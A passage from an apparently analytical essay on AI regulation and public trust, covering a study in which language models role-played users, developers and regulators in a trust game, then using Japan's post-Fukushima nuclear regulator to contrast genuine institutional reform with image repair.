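Buscemi and colleagues replaced the players with language models, each acting as a user, a developer or a regulator. They ran single games and series of ten rounds, using either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large for all three roles. The models were generally less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicted. In single games with GPT-4o, users who based their trust on evidence encouraged strict regulation and safe AI, as in the original model. With Mistral Large, the same approach led to low trust. Buscemi and colleagues warn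 that conditional trust may make cooperation worse.

The result depends on which language model plays, so it is weak evidence about how people would behave. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may partly be repeating attitudes to AI from its training data. The experiment is more useful as a warning to anyone planning to ask a language model for advice on regulation.

Neither version can show that real users keep regulators honest, because both assume the conditions that are hardest to meet. They assume that users learn for free, and without error, whether a regulator is strict, which the public can't easily find out about AISI or CAISSI. They also assume that users can refuse to use AI, but Knowles and Richards pointed out that banks and employers often apply it to people who never chose it. Finally, they assume that the regulator earns more when more people adopt AI. AISI doesn't,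 so losing public trust wouldn't directly reduce its income, and ministers or MPs would have to supply the pressure. A regulator that did profit from adoption would have a reason to promote AI as well as police it, as the old Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

### Repairing an institution and repairing its image

After a failure, an overseer can change how it works or how it looks to the public. The two are easy to confuse because overseers announce both. To tell them apart, the public can ask whether the change would make another failure less likely even if nobody heard about it. AISI's new live monitoring would, provided it works, but an advertising campaign about AISI's commitment to safety would not.

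Image repair can succeed for a while. Peter Kim and colleagues, in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), asked people to judge a job applicant accused of having filed an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the rules. A denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate dishonesty, though it did worse if evidence of guilt came out later. An organisation that cares only about its image therefore has a reason to admit incompetence and deny dishonesty, regardless of what it actually did.

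In July 2011 electricity companies revealed that Japan's old nuclear regulator had, several years earlier, asked them to bring supporters to public meetings about nuclear fuel, and had asked one company to have residents put favourable questions. This damaged the image the regulator had been trying to improve. The meetings might well have reassured people who attended, but once they learned of the arrangement, they had reason to doubt every other reassurance they had received.

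The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced it in September 2012, operates under substantially different rules. Parliament has to approve its five commissioners. It can make operators bring old reactors up to new standards, which its predecessor could not, and the law restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. It also broadcasts its meetings online, which helps its image and makes private favours harder to arrange.

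Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has made decisions that a captured regulator would be unlikely to make, because they cost operators so much. These decisions are evidence of independence that a clean record could not provide. In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after serious security failures, and it kept the ban in place until December 2023. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart under the new standards, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga plant.

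Public opinion has recovered slowly and incompletely. In February 2023 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found 51% of voters in favour of restarting reactors and 42% against, the first majority in favour since the accident. But electricity prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, so voters may have favoured restarts because they wanted cheaper power, not because they had gained confidence in the regulator. Courts have not always deferred to the regulator. In March 2016 a judge in Otsu stopped two reactors it had approved at the Takahama plant.

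Kashiwazaki-Kariwa shows that people can still distrust a plant's operator after its regulator improves. The authority approved the safety of two of the plant's reactors in December 2017, but by custom TEPCO also needed the agreement of the governor of Niigata, the surrounding prefecture, who didn't give it until November 2025. In a survey the prefecture published a month earlier, 60% of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant. Those residents may have thought the new regulator was competent but still not wanted to live near a reactor run by the company that had falsified its records.
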